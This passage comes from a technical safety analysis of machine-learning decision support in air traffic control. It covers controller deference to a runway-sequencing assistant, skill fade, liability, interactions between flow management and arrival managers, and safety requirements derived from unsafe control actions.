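Stroeve and colleagues build the first of their two published scenarios around the last possibility. An arrival is first in the order, and a departure is waiting at the runway entrance. The assistant then predicts that the arrival will land late enough for the departure to go first, and swaps them. The prediction may be correct, because something has delayed the arrival, or wrong, for instance because the training data did not represent the actual wind. Something near the runway distracts the controller, who misses the blinking. The controller returns to the strips, is briefly confused, and clears the departure for take-off because the strips show it as next. By now the arrival is close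 to the runway, and its crew breaks off the landing to avoid a collision.

A hypothetical example shows how the delay and the prediction error combine. Suppose the departure needs 110 seconds after its clearance to leave the runway, and the assistant predicts a landing in 150 seconds.

| | Arrival lands after 150 s, as predicted | Arrival lands after 120 s |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller clears the departure at once** | 40 s to spare | 10 s to spare |
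| **Controller clears it 30 s later** | 10 s to spare | 20 s short |

Either the distraction or the prediction error alone would leave a thin margin, but together they take up more time than is available. Even if the prediction had been correct and the advice sound, a slightly longer delay by the controller would have led to the same aborted landing. The controller defers to the advised order unintentionally, because they do not know it has changed and so cannot decide whether to check it.

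Controllers can realistically miss a change in the advised order. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) report in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* that some participants in the assistant's first trial missed the arrows that signalled a change of order. They also examined a change of shift during a reorder, when the incoming controller has to form a picture of the traffic immediately. They recommend adding a short briefing about the assistant to the handover checklist. This would help only with changes the outgoing controller had noticed.

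Another of Kirwan and colleagues' scenarios has the opposite problem, in which the link between the assistant and the display fails and the strips don't move even though the order has changed.

The alternative is to make the controller accept or reject every change. Stroeve and colleagues describe a day of hazard analysis with controllers that produced two suggestions of this kind: a function for accepting or rejecting a change, and a short grace period before a new order takes effect. But each response takes attention. Bakker, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Visual Interface*, cite research suggesting that people are poorly suited to accepting or rejecting single computer-generated solutions. Doing so can disturb their work, and they also have to figure out the reason for each solution. Controllers who have to respond many times an hour may also start accepting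 changes without checking them.

Restoring the old order when nobody answers would prevent the first scenario, but it would be dangerous if the assistant had moved a fast arrival ahead of a departure and the controller missed the change. The arrival cannot stop in the air, while the departure can wait at the runway entrance. There is a good case for letting an unanswered change stand when it puts an arrival first, and for requiring an answer when it puts a departure in front of an approaching aircraft.

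### A controller who disagrees

In the second scenario, the departure is first and the arrival second. The assistant predicts that the arrival will land too soon for the departure to take off first, so it swaps them. The controller notices the change, thinks there is enough time, and clears the departure anyway.

If the arrival has taken a shortcut, the assistant is right, the controller has been too optimistic, and the arriving crew may have to abandon the landing. If the prediction is wrong, the departure leaves on time and the controller has avoided a needless delay. The controller takes the same action for the same reason in both cases. Stroeve and colleagues note that either scenario could end in a runway collision if nobody recognises the danger in time.

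The controller may still be able to tell the two cases apart. An arrival that has cut a corner is visibly off the usual path on radar. When the assistant's explanation is that an aircraft is approaching too fast, the planned display also highlights that aircraft's speed on the radar. Such an explanation is useful because the controller can check it against something other than the assistant's prediction.

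Asking the crew may be less reliable. Pilots fly by indicated airspeed, but their arrival time depends on speed over the ground, a difference mentioned in the hazard analysis. In a strong tailwind, a crew can truthfully report flying the assigned speed and still arrive early.

Six people took part in the hazard analysis, including three tower controllers who had used the assistant in a simulator. The group judged a false catch-up alert to be more serious than a missed catch-up, where the assistant fails to notice that one aircraft is closing on another. After a missed catch-up, controllers would do the job as they do today, though perhaps a little late if they had come to rely on the assistant. A false alert produces a new order that could be dangerous, and it damages trust. This reasoning is convincing for controllers who still watch the traffic closely, but the more a controller relies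 on the alerts, the more serious a missed one becomes.

A false alarm can also put pressure on a controller who is right. The design team told reviewers that the strip would blink and show an exclamation mark if a controller did something potentially unsafe. The software would base this warning on its own predicted landing times. If the prediction in the second scenario is wrong, the controller could see a warning while correctly clearing the departure.

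### What eight controllers thought of the assistant

In spring 2025, eight tower controllers with 3 to 17 years of experience (8.7 on average) tried the final prototype, one at a time, in a full-scale training simulator of the Alicante tower. Each learned to use the assistant and then worked through a long scenario with periods of 40 landings and take-offs an hour. They could use the assistant or ignore it. Researchers interviewed them afterwards about its usefulness, accuracy and performance.

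The controllers liked the tool most as an additional safety net, because its alerts drew attention to possible conflicts. They found its explanations clear, and all of them agreed that it adapted properly to their decisions. Some wanted explanations earlier to give them more time to react. They also asked for order changes that were easier to see, faster recalculation, and a clearer meaning for the blinking and exclamation marks.

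A delay in explaining a change matters more under the ten-second rule. If the reason appeared four seconds after the strips started blinking, the controller would have six seconds to read it, look at the radar and decide before the blinking stopped.

Some controllers also found the assistant a bit conservative and sometimes inefficient. This teaches controllers to override it. Once they have learned that the software leaves more room than necessary, they will be quicker to close the next wide gap, even when an aircraft needs it.

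The results are opinions from interviews. Stroeve and colleagues do not report how often the controllers followed or rejected the advice, and they acknowledge that the trials did not test whether controllers detect the assistant's mistakes. The praise for the safety net is one-sided because interviewees can report the conflicts that an alert helped them see, but not the wrong orders they followed without noticing.

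Showing each of the eight controllers one wrong order would not have settled the matter either. Even if all eight had caught the error, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as 31%, because at that rate eight controllers would all catch the error about one time in twenty.

### Acceptance is a poor measure of safety

Rossi writes that low acceptance by controllers limits the use of arrival managers. He mainly blames the display, which showed the delay advice on a separate screen instead of in the aircraft's label on the radar. A controller who has no time to look at a second screen may depart from the advised order without deciding to.

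Rossi proposes showing the delay in the radar label, coloured by size. Only two controllers answered his questionnaire, so it is weak evidence for any particular design, but the problem he identifies is plausible. Showing the delay in the label would presumably make controllers act on it more often, including when it is wrong.

The acceptance rate is a poor measure of safety. Suppose an arrival manager gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 20 are unsound.

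| | Rejects | Acceptance rate | Unsound advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | Nothing | 100% | 20 |
| Controller 2 | 18 unsound, 18 sound | 96.4% | 2 |
| Controller 3 | 36 at random | 96.4% | about 19 |

The second and third controllers have the same acceptance rate, but the third follows almost ten times as much bad advice. To tell them apart, someone has to judge whether each piece of advice was sound, which is difficult in live traffic because nobody sees what would have happened after the other choice.

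Bakker and colleagues worked with the Dutch air navigation provider LVNL to build a display that proposes no order for the controller to accept. It is designed for the controller who merges arrivals in the busy sector south of Amsterdam. When the controller selects an aircraft, the display draws an arc at the latest point where the aircraft can start descending and still reach the next waypoint at the required height. It also shows how closely another aircraft will pass if neither changes course or speed. The controller can try out a solution before giving any instruction.

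Eight semiprofessional controllers used both this display and a replica of the current one. With the new display, aircraft kept to their altitude restrictions better, and in the more complex scenarios controllers needed to give fewer instructions. Two professional controllers who assessed it during development were positive but worried about clutter.

The experiment provides little evidence about override and deference, because the researchers told participants to rely on the display and not on their operational experience. This made the results more consistent but removed the judgement that would lead a controller to doubt the display. The simulated wind was constant over time and at every height, which made the arc more trustworthy than it would be in real weather. Even a display that gives no advice contains predictions, and a controller can defer to a misplaced arc just as they might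 defer to a wrong landing order.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

Controllers can recognise bad advice only if they have some idea of what good advice looks like. They learn this by sequencing traffic themselves, the task the software takes over. The controllers in the Alicante hazard analysis suggested using the assistant only part of the time so they would keep their skills. In an interview for the study, a director of the air traffic company that helped develop the assistant named preventing "skill fade" as the most pressing subject for research.

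Stroeve and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for new controllers. Experienced controllers learned to sequence aircraft without the assistant and can compare its advice with that experience, which controllers who have always used it may never gain. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the judgement of practitioners and safety specialists, not from measurements of declining skill.

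The earlier formula gives an idea of the effect of losing skill. Suppose the controller's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. With software that is right 92% of the time, the controller would be right in 26% of disagreements instead of 44%, so it would be reasonable to defer more often. But on a day when an unusual wind reduces the software's accuracy to 70%, the controller would be right in 63% of disagreements instead of 79%, and so would be a weaker defence against the software's errors.

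Controllers would also need to be able to sequence traffic without the assistant at short notice. Asked about a hypothetical runway incident involving the assistant, the director said the company would relieve the controller, suspend the assistant while specialists checked it, and restore the service quickly, probably at lower capacity. The remaining controllers would then have to do the sequencing themselves straight after an incident. Practising without the assistant in quiet hours would not prepare them well, since almost any order works when aircraft are far apart. They would have to practise during fairly busy periods, which is when they most want to use the assistant.

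### Advice that suits one controller

Some controllers work with smaller margins than others, but the Alicante assistant gives them all the same advice. The trials suggested that this limits how much it can improve efficiency. According to Stroeve and colleagues, it would need to learn from each controller's way of working and adapt to it in order to improve efficiency further. Bakker and colleagues cite research in which users' acceptance of a support tool depended on how well it matched their capabilities and strategies.

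Stroeve and colleagues nevertheless warn that teamwork and training may suffer if the software calibrates risk differently for each controller. The software could also lose some of its safety value, because a controller who prefers small margins would get advice with small margins.

The objection to adapting the software to individual controllers is stronger in arrival management than in a tower. An approach controller, several en-route controllers and a sequence manager all work from one order, which cannot match all their styles. Suppose one approach controller prefers gaps of 90 seconds, the next prefers 110, and the software adapts when they hand over. The last aircraft in a queue of ten suddenly has to lose another three minutes. The en-route controllers, who have been slowing it to meet the old time, receive a new one because an approach controller in another building has gone off shift.

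Matched advice also makes mistakes harder to notice. When the software and the controller reach the same order independently, their agreement is some evidence that the order is good. But if the software learned from that controller's past decisions, the agreement only shows that it learned them well. A controller who habitually underestimates tailwinds would get advice with the same bias and find it reassuring.

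Developers could still adapt the parts that nobody else depends on, such as the length of an explanation. The controllers at Alicante wanted shorter texts in heavy traffic. Within a sector, the software might also suggest a speed change to one controller and a longer path to another, as long as the aircraft leaves the sector at the same time and height.

### Who answers for bad advice?

A controller's choice may also depend on who will take the blame. Stroeve and colleagues consider an accident involving a controller and an assistant, and distinguish four cases:

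- The assistant makes a serious error that the controller cannot override.
- The controller makes a serious error without using the assistant.
- The assistant gives wrong advice and the controller trusts it.
- The assistant gives safer advice and the controller ignores it.

They expect courts to find the first two more straightforward. In the other two, the controller was formally in command and made the decision, and so could be liable for following the advice or for rejecting it. They acknowledge that the analysis is speculative, because no court has yet decided such a case.

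If controllers are liable either way, they may choose the decision that is easier to defend. This would push them towards deference, because a controller who followed wrong advice can argue that any colleague would have done the same, while one who rejected good advice has to explain why. But a controller who expects blame for trusting the software might instead ignore it altogether, and so miss its warnings. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on how an organisation treats the first few incidents.

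The European air traffic control principle of "just culture" could reduce both pressures. Under it, an organisation does not blame a controller for an honest mistake that another controller would probably have made in the same position. Stroeve and colleagues apply this principle to an assistant that is nearly always right. People will naturally come to rely on it, and managers may raise the traffic level because it works so well. The researchers argue that it is then too simple to accuse people of "complacency", because the system has encouraged the behaviour.

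At 40 movements an hour, a tower controller has an average of 90 seconds for each aircraft, including every radio call and every look at the runway. At 45 movements an hour, the average is 80 seconds. If an organisation uses the assistant to handle more aircraft, the controller loses some of the time available for checking its advice. Holding the controller responsible for that check makes sense only if the schedule leaves time for it.

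The Alicante study also found that nobody had defined the responsibilities of the assistant's developers. Stroeve and colleagues recommend defining them and trying out the legal arguments in mock cases before a real accident. The ten-second rule would be a good subject for a mock case. The company expects to store the assistant's logs after an incident. Unless the logs distinguish unanswered changes from accepted ones, they could make it look as if controllers agreed to orders they never saw.

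## How do flow management and the arrival manager act on each other?

Flow managers largely determine how many aircraft a controller has to handle in an hour, often before those aircraft take off. They work from forecasts of how many flights will arrive and how many the runway can take. The arrival manager uses forecasts of the same two quantities, so each system can correct the other's errors or make them worse. The worked figures and the table of unsafe control actions below are illustrative.

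### Four flow measures

Flow managers start from the declared arrival rate, which is the number of landings per hour that airport staff expect the runway to handle. This rate changes with the weather. For example, if controllers keep aircraft 3.75 nautical miles apart on final approach at a ground speed of 150 knots, one lands every 90 seconds, or 40 per hour. If the headwind increases by 22 knots, the same distance takes about 105 seconds to fly, and only 34 aircraft can land per hour.

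Traffic may also have to slow down for reasons unrelated to weather. According to Fox Business' *Major US airports face ground stops and flight delays*, a disabled aircraft on the runway led to a ground stop at Boston on a Sunday in October 2025, and a staffing shortage reportedly led to one at Los Angeles the same day. In a ground stop, flights bound for the affected airport may not take off.

A ground delay is milder and gives each flight a later take-off time. On the same Sunday, ground delays averaged 82 minutes at Newark and 44 at San Francisco. European flow managers issue similar delays, called regulations, when demand exceeds capacity (Mas-Pujol and Delgado, 2024, *Prediction of ATFM impact for individual flights*). A European take-off slot normally lets a flight leave between 5 minutes before and 10 minutes after its assigned time. At 40 landings an hour, that window covers ten places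 in the queue, so take-off slots thin out the traffic but don't set the landing order.

Miles-in-trail spacing sets a minimum distance between successive aircraft in one stream. At 420 knots, a 20-mile minimum allows at most 21 aircraft an hour, so two such streams can deliver up to 42. The spacing does not prevent aircraft from different streams from reaching the merge point at the same time.

A target time of arrival (TTA) is a planned time at the airport or a named point, which flow managers or the airport set, usually before departure. The arrival manager's own target time comes later and is more precise. SESAR's *Final Project Report* describes locally generated target times that complement the take-off slot. In the demonstrations in the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *FAIR STREAM*, the TTA replaced the slot as the flow measure. A take-off slot controls only the departure, so a crew that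 leaves 20 minutes late and then gets a more direct route may still land in the peak that the delay was meant to relieve. A TTA gives the crew a reason to slow down.

### A slow loop around a fast one

In the control structure, these measures form an outer loop around the arrival manager's inner one.

| | Flow management | Arrival manager |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on | Mainly flights that have not taken off | Mainly flights in the air |
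| Time before an action changes the landings | At least one flight time, often an hour or more | Minutes to about half an hour |
| Feedback it needs from the other | Landings achieved, delay in the queue, places reserved for short flights | New take-off times, planned rate changes, delay already taken on the ground |

The inner loop can smooth out small errors in the flow plan, for example by spreading out five aircraft that were due within two minutes, but it cannot reduce the number of aircraft in the queue. Once the delay exceeds what the airspace can absorb, only the outer loop can reduce demand, and its effect comes late.

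People carry much of the feedback between the loops. *Cognitive Task Analyses of Air Traffic Management (ATM) Workforce* (Hall, Grigg and colleagues, 2025) reports that traffic management coordinators in US en-route centres direct the flows and put the measures into effect. The coordinators do not control individual aircraft, so when a queue builds, either a radar controller has to tell them or they have to notice it on their own displays.

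The feedback is often poor. According to the FAA's *SMART One Pager*, airlines, other operators and the FAA often plan from different data and on different timelines, and conflicts may not become apparent until flights are at the gate, taxiing or airborne. In STPA's terms, their process models differ. By then it may be too late to delay departure, which is the cheapest remedy.

### Forty arrivals an hour for a runway that takes 34

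Suppose the headwind has reduced the runway to 34 landings an hour, but flow managers still release enough flights for 40. With r arrivals an hour, c landings an hour and t hours elapsed,

aircraft waiting = (r − c)t, and wait of the last arrival = (r − c)t / c.

After two hours, 80 aircraft have arrived and 68 have landed. Twelve are waiting, and the last of them will wait 12/34 of an hour, or about 21 minutes.

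Even if the flow managers notice the mistake at that point and immediately hold departures, flights already in the air keep coming. If each flight takes one hour, the queue grows to 18 aircraft and the longest wait to 32 minutes before the correction has any effect. If the managers then release 30 flights an hour, the queue shrinks by four aircraft an hour and takes four and a half hours to clear.

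The en-route sectors can absorb only part of the delay. If they absorb three minutes per aircraft, the maximum in the Reims trial, the twelfth aircraft must still lose 18 minutes, which takes four or five circuits of a holding pattern. Controllers separate aircraft in a holding stack by 1,000 feet vertically, so 12 aircraft fill six levels in each of two stacks.

Delay also makes sectors more crowded without adding any flights. The average number of aircraft in a sector equals the hourly entry rate multiplied by the average time, in hours, that each aircraft spends there. If 20 aircraft enter each hour and each takes 12 minutes to cross, the sector contains four on average. If each is delayed there by another 12 minutes, it contains eight. A flow manager who counts only entries per hour would see no change, although the controller has twice as many aircraft to keep apart.

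Fuel sets a third limit. In this queue, each aircraft waits about 16 seconds longer than the one before. If every crew had enough fuel to hold for 15 minutes before diverting, the first diversion would come about 85 minutes after the mistake began. Diverted aircraft would then join the queue at another airport, whose flow managers had not planned for them.

The opposite mistake, releasing 34 flights an hour to a runway that can take 40, wastes 12 landing places in two hours. That causes delay and costs money but leads to none of the hazards in the earlier analysis. A cautious flow manager would therefore choose the lower rate when the forecast is uncertain, although airlines would press for the higher one. Flow managers sometimes also want a short queue in the air, so that another aircraft is ready to land if one arrives late.

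### Two delays for one excess

The two loops can delay the same flight for the same congestion. Suppose flow managers hold a flight at the gate for 20 minutes so that it arrives when the runway has room. The arrival manager sequences aircraft by ETA and has no record of the ground delay. If late flights have filled that gap, it delays this one by another eight minutes. The second delay is unfair and can also affect safety, because a crew who expected to take all the delay at the gate may have loaded little fuel for holding.

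The arrival manager could give the flight credit for its ground delay, but then another aircraft has to wait longer, and that one may have less fuel. The credit would have to depend on fuel, and the software usually has no fuel data.

The loops can also both correct for the same excess and leave runway capacity unused. Suppose 46 flights are due between 11:00 and 12:00, and the runway can take 40. Flow managers hold six flights on the ground so that they arrive in the following hour. The arrival manager does not receive the new take-off times, so it keeps places for those six among its first 40 and delays the last six of the airborne flights past noon, and only 34 aircraft land in the hour.

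When it becomes apparent that the flights have not taken off, the software can close the gaps in the planned sequence, but aircraft that have already slowed down cannot recover the lost minutes. The next hour now has 12 extra flights. If 36 were already due, the total is 48, a bigger overload than the original one. If flow managers respond by holding more departures, they could move the overload from hour to hour all afternoon.

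### Miles-in-trail against the target time

Suppose aircraft A, B and C are in one stream, the runway has free places 90 seconds apart, and a 20-mile spacing restriction applies en route. At 420 knots, 20 miles takes 171 seconds, so B arrives 81 seconds after its target time and C 162 seconds after.

To recover the lost time over the next 200 miles, B would have to fly at 441 knots and C at 464. C probably cannot, and any aircraft that speeds up reduces the distance the restriction requires it to keep. A controller who must keep aircraft 20 miles apart and also meet the displayed times to within a minute has conflicting instructions. Someone has to decide beforehand which takes priority, or one sector may keep the distance while the next tries to recover the time.

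Creating the spacing also takes room. If the three aircraft enter a sector 10 miles apart, its controller has to slow or turn B to move it back 10 miles, and C to move it back 20. This delays C by nearly three minutes in a sector that may already be full, even if the runway has places free.

### Flights that take off inside the tool's range

As the arrival manager's range grows, more flights depart from airports inside it. The European xStream trials used ranges of at least 200 nautical miles, and up to 350 when delays were high, according to CORDIS's project summary, *Cross Border SESAR Trials for Enhanced Arrival Management*. A flight from an airport 200 miles away may still be at the gate when the software is already sequencing the aircraft that will land just before and after it.

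If the sequence manager reserves a place and the flight leaves six minutes late, that place stays empty and the flight needs another, four places further back. If the sequence manager doesn't reserve a place, the flight takes off when the queue is already full. It spends little time in cruise, so it can lose little time by slowing down, and approach control must absorb most of its delay. Such flights can cause much of the manual work, as they did in the Phoenix simulation.

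Developers would improve arrival predictions far more by predicting take-off times more accurately than by refining the model of the flight itself. Suppose the errors in predicted take-off time and flight time are independent, with standard deviations of 240 and 60 seconds. The arrival error then has a standard deviation of √(240² + 60²), or about 247 seconds. Halving the flight-time error reduces this only to 242 seconds.

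The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *EFFICIENT MANAGEMENT OF ARRIVAL FLOWS* instead proposes applying the arrival constraint on the ground, before the engines start. The crew then waits at the gate and leaves at a time that fits the arrival queue. This works only if the departure airport can keep to that time, despite late passengers and queues for its own runway.

### Forecasts that cause their own errors

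A flow forecast prompts people to prevent what it predicts. If a model predicts 46 arrivals in an hour for a runway that can take 40, flow managers hold six flights and 40 arrive. Compared with the outcome, the forecast was six too high, although it was right about what would have happened without the holds.

Retraining on such outcomes teaches the model to predict 40 in similar conditions. The managers then see no reason to act, 46 aircraft arrive, and controllers have to hold the extra six in the air. The next retraining may raise the forecast again. Developers can avoid this only if they store every measure with the forecast that prompted it and estimate what demand would have been without it.

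### Setting and lifting a measure

These unsafe control actions apply to flow managers, except where the table names the sequence manager.

| How it goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Do not reduce releases when expected arrivals exceed the landing rate by more than the airspace can absorb | Overload, fuel |
| Not given | Sequence manager does not lower the landing rate when a headwind has lengthened the time between landings | Separation, overload |
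| Given | Require miles-in-trail spacing from a sector that has no room to create it | Separation, overload |
| Given | Release a short flight when the stacks are full and it has no place in the order | Overload, fuel |
| Too early | Raise the rate on a forecast of clearing fog while the fog remains | Overload, fuel |
| Too late | Hold departures after most of the excess flights have taken off | Overload, fuel |
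| Stopped too soon | Lift a ground delay while earlier arrivals are still holding | Overload, fuel |
| Kept too long | Keep a miles-in-trail restriction after the congestion has gone, when the upstream sector is full | Separation, overload |

Lifting a measure needs as much planning as setting it. On 13 November 2026, a telecommunications outage led the FAA to halt flights across the United States for about four hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). More than 10,000 flights were late that day, and airlines cancelled 5,000. If a hub normally receives 30 flights an hour, a four-hour stop leaves 120 waiting on the ground. If they all left when the stop ended, alongside the normal traffic, the hub would receive several hours' worth of arrivals at once. Flow managers have to release the waiting flights gradually, at a rate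 that allows for flights already in the air.

### A peak that the model has already flattened

The following hypothetical loss scenario begins with a biased learned ETA. At a hub, 46 aircraft would reach the runway between 10:00 and 11:00 every weekday if nobody delayed them. The runway normally takes 40 an hour, so controllers delay each aircraft slightly more than the one before, and the last lands at 11:09. A developer trains an ETA model on the recorded landing times, with the hour of the day as one input. The model learns the usual delay along with the flying time, so it predicts 11:09 for the last aircraft when the correct ETA is 11:00.

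Flow managers use the same model to count arrivals. On a normal day, the model gives a count of 40 for the hour, exactly the declared rate, because the runway never landed more than 40 in the training data. The count therefore leaves out the six arrivals above the declared rate.

One morning, a headwind reduces the landing rate to 34 aircraft an hour. The flow managers compare 34 with 40 and hold six flights, but the true excess is 12. The remaining 40 aircraft arrive evenly over an hour in which only 34 can land, so six are still waiting at 11:00.

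With correct ETAs, the arrival manager would show long delays early enough for en-route controllers to slow the aircraft and warn the flow managers. But it uses the same biased predictions, with this result for the last aircraft:

| | With the correct ETA | With the learned ETA |
|---|---|---|
| ETA | 11:00:00 | 11:09:00 |
| Target time at 34 landings an hour | 11:10:35 | 11:10:35 |
| Time to lose | 10 min 35 s | 1 min 35 s |

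The en-route controllers absorb the minute and a half of delay shown on their screens. Approach control then has to absorb nine more minutes at low level in a strong wind. The aircraft ahead have smaller hidden delays of the same kind. If a storm closes one of the stacks, or a crew has planned fuel for only the displayed delay, little margin remains before the overload and fuel hazards occur.

The unsafe control action is "flow managers release 40 flights for an hour in which the runway can take 34." The flow managers acted sensibly on the count they had. The model would have looked accurate in a test against recorded landing times, and the two systems would have agreed perfectly because both had the same error. A record of how much delay controllers gave each flight would have revealed the error, but in this scenario neither system receives one.

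### Trials that joined the two loops

European trials have tested ways to connect flow measures to the arrival order, mostly through target times of arrival (TTAs). The FAIR STREAM consortium included the French, German and Swiss air navigation providers, Air France and Lufthansa. Its flight trials covered the period before departure, the en-route phase and entry into the arrival manager's range. Avionics Today's *SESAR team validates target time of arrival* (2014) reports that the consortium validated the TTA procedure, which lets the network manager, controllers and airlines share information and plan arrivals earlier.

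xStream went further, with trials at London, Paris, Zurich and other places between 2017 and 2019. CORDIS reports fuel savings of up to 30 kilograms per flight in the arrival phase, and a reduction of up to 5% in flow-management delay for arrivals. The summary also credits TTAs with making short-haul flights keep better to the planned sequence. These results support joining the loops, but "up to" gives the best case rather than the average, and the project combined so many changes that the contribution of each is hard to judge. The benefits it lists are environmental and operational, with no measured change in losses of separation.

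xStream also dealt with a problem that grows with range. When several airports' arrival managers send delay requests to the same upstream sector, the flows compete, conflicts appear and the controllers' workload rises. The project concluded that the centres need a joint procedure for checking whether a sector can carry out the requests. An airport's own queue may look manageable while its requests overload a sector 300 miles away.

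In June 2022, Air France and the French air navigation service provider DSNA ran a trial in shadow mode, alongside live traffic but without using the output. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that the airline, local flow managers and the European network manager chose together which delayed arrivals to prioritise, to plan a better landing order. The trial showed that the procedure was feasible. Because the new order was not used, the trial could not show how flights and controllers would have responded to it.

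The closest US field evaluation concerns departures. NASA tested a rerouting tool that uses machine learning. It identified 3,870 candidate flights in the Houston terminal area in fiscal year 2025, and airlines approved 62% of its proposals. The tool predicted departure times more accurately than the FAA's existing flow system at every airport evaluated. NASA did not test it for arrival metering, but better departure predictions would help most with short flights, whose arrival-time errors come mainly from errors in the predicted take-off time.

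### Learned tools in flow management

Learned models came into use in flow management sooner than in the controller's arrival display. EUROCONTROL's *Forecast of the ATFM delay evolution for a regulated flight (FADE)* (2022) describes a European tool that forecasts how the delay of a flight with a take-off slot will develop. Airlines have been able to use it since May 2023, and EUROCONTROL planned a live trial for airports and air navigation providers in 2026. If many airlines respond to the same forecast by changing routes or cancelling flights, they will change the delay it predicted.

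EUROCONTROL also has a learned model that predicts whether a flight will break an airport's night curfew. Another service, COAST, supports spacing on final approach by giving airports models fitted to their own weather and flight records, according to EUROCONTROL's *AI for the European Aviation Network*. A spacing model could affect both loops, because the gap between landings determines the arrival rate. Dalmau, Trzmiel and Kirby (2025) work on ETA prediction in *Combining Machine Learning Models to Improve Estimated Time of Arrival Predictions*.

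The US FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract in June 2026 (Reuters, *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules*, 2026). Under the contract, Flow Management Data and Services will replace the FAA's ageing flow system, and Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) will use its data to coordinate schedules and routes before aircraft depart, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* describes SMART as predictive machine learning rather than generative AI.

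SMART began limited operations around Washington on 21 September 2026, and on 10 November the FAA announced its expansion to all 22 en-route centres. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to use them. These reviews may catch bad recommendations, but each takes time, during which the weather or the queue may change.

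The FAA says SMART helped reroute 180 flights by then, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. That is fewer than four flights a day over 50 days, and the savings are estimates because nobody flew the original routes for comparison. At 40 landings an hour, a flight that arrives 10 minutes early moves up six or seven places in the arrival manager's sequence. If the queue is full, the flight may lose the saved minutes in holding or delay other aircraft.

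According to *ИИ-система за $875 млн будет помогать управлять воздушным движением* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, SMART also suggests a landing order. The Department of Transportation's description mentions only schedules, routes, and departure and arrival times. If the article is right, facilities could receive different landing orders from SMART and the arrival manager, and would need a rule for which to follow.

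According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. It still belongs in a safety analysis because its recommendations can change how many aircraft enter a sector. In October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend the rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation period, but the FAA expanded the tool nationwide after 50 days. According to Davis, officials said that testing, training and assessments had taken place before the expansion, but AVweb reports that the FAA's announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions on testing and training.

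The controllers' union said it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and could not yet judge its effect on controllers (WWNO, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026). Sector controllers would be among the first to notice if a reroute that saved fuel also overloaded their airspace, so the FAA needs a way to get their reports to the specialists in Washington.

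## Which safety requirements and tests follow?

An analyst turns an unsafe control action into a requirement by reversing it. "The arrival manager publishes target times for the wrong landing direction" becomes "The arrival manager must not publish target times for the wrong landing direction." This requirement states the goal but doesn't tell an engineer what to build, so the analyst looks at the cause. In the runway-change scenario, the cause was the selector's rule for choosing an ETA model. The fix therefore belongs in the software around the models, because retraining either model would not have removed the fault.

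The requirements, thresholds and worked figures below are illustrations unless they come from a named source.

| Unsafe control action | Cause | Requirement | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sector delays an aircraft under the old order while another works to the new one | Late or lost update | Number every order and have each unit acknowledge it | Surrounding software |
| Arrival manager changes the order too late | The rule ignores how long a swap takes | Block swaps that no longer fit | Surrounding software |
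| Arrival manager publishes a time the aircraft cannot meet | Nothing checks speed and route limits | Check every target time before publishing it | Surrounding software |
| Arrival manager shows no time to lose when the aircraft needs a delay | The model learned from landing times that include controllers' delays | Predict the undelayed arrival | Learned component |
| Arrival manager publishes times based on a prediction far outside the training data | Unusual wind or traffic | Warn, then use a conventional predictor | Surrounding software |
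| Approach controller follows a wrong order | A near-guess looks as settled as a near-certainty | Mark doubtful pairs | Display |
| Controller keeps to an order that a neighbour has overridden | The override appears only as a radar track | Show overrides to affected sectors | Display |
| Arrival manager plans for the wrong landing direction | The selector uses the current direction | Select by each aircraft's landing direction; agree the changeover time | Surrounding software, procedure |
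| Arrival manager leaves an old order on the screen | Nothing shows the data's age | Show the age and mark old times | Display |
| Flow managers release too many flights | Nobody stored the delays that hid the peak | Store advice, delays and responses | Organisation |

### One numbered order for everyone

Suppose the arrival manager is about to replace order 41 with order 42. Each unit's system acknowledges the new order, and once the last acknowledgement arrives, the software signals all units to switch. For aircraft A and B at the merge point, this would prevent most cases in which only one sector has the new order. But it makes it more common for every sector to have the old order while A is running late, since a single unit that fails to acknowledge now delays the switch for all the others. After a time limit, the sequence manager would have to telephone that unit.

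If each of six units acknowledges a new list in time 99% of the time, all six do so 94% of the time. With a new list every 20 seconds, the sequence manager would have to make about ten calls an hour. If only changes of order need an acknowledgement, and there are 12 an hour, the manager would make fewer than one call an hour.

The instruction to switch can also get lost. Two parties exchanging messages over an unreliable link can never both be certain that they agree, because the sender of the last message can't know whether it arrived. Every screen should therefore show the order number, so that two controllers can compare it by telephone. Even when the numbers match, a controller may still be carrying out a delay assigned under the old order.

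A limit on late reordering has to allow for the time a swap takes. For A to drop behind B, it has to lose 80 seconds, which takes about 27 minutes at the speed reduction used in the Reims trial. But a fixed cut-off at 27 minutes can preserve an order that is also impossible, because with A running late, B would have to lose 100 seconds to stay behind it, which takes even longer. The software should compare both orders and, if neither fits in the time left, alert the approach controller to a likely conflict.

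Stroeve and colleagues report that the hazard analysis at Alicante led to the idea of limiting each change of order to three flight strips, so that one change could not set off a cascade of others. That limit suits a tower controller, who works with the next few aircraft. In a full arrival queue, one aborted landing can change many more target times, and a limit of three would leave the fourth aircraft with a target time now assigned to another aircraft.

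### Times an aircraft can fly

For the third requirement, conventional software calculates the earliest and latest time each aircraft can reach the runway, given its remaining route, speed limits and the forecast wind, and checks that the target time lies between them. In the runway-change scenario, this check would have detected E's impossible target time, provided the display showed the result and not a zero.

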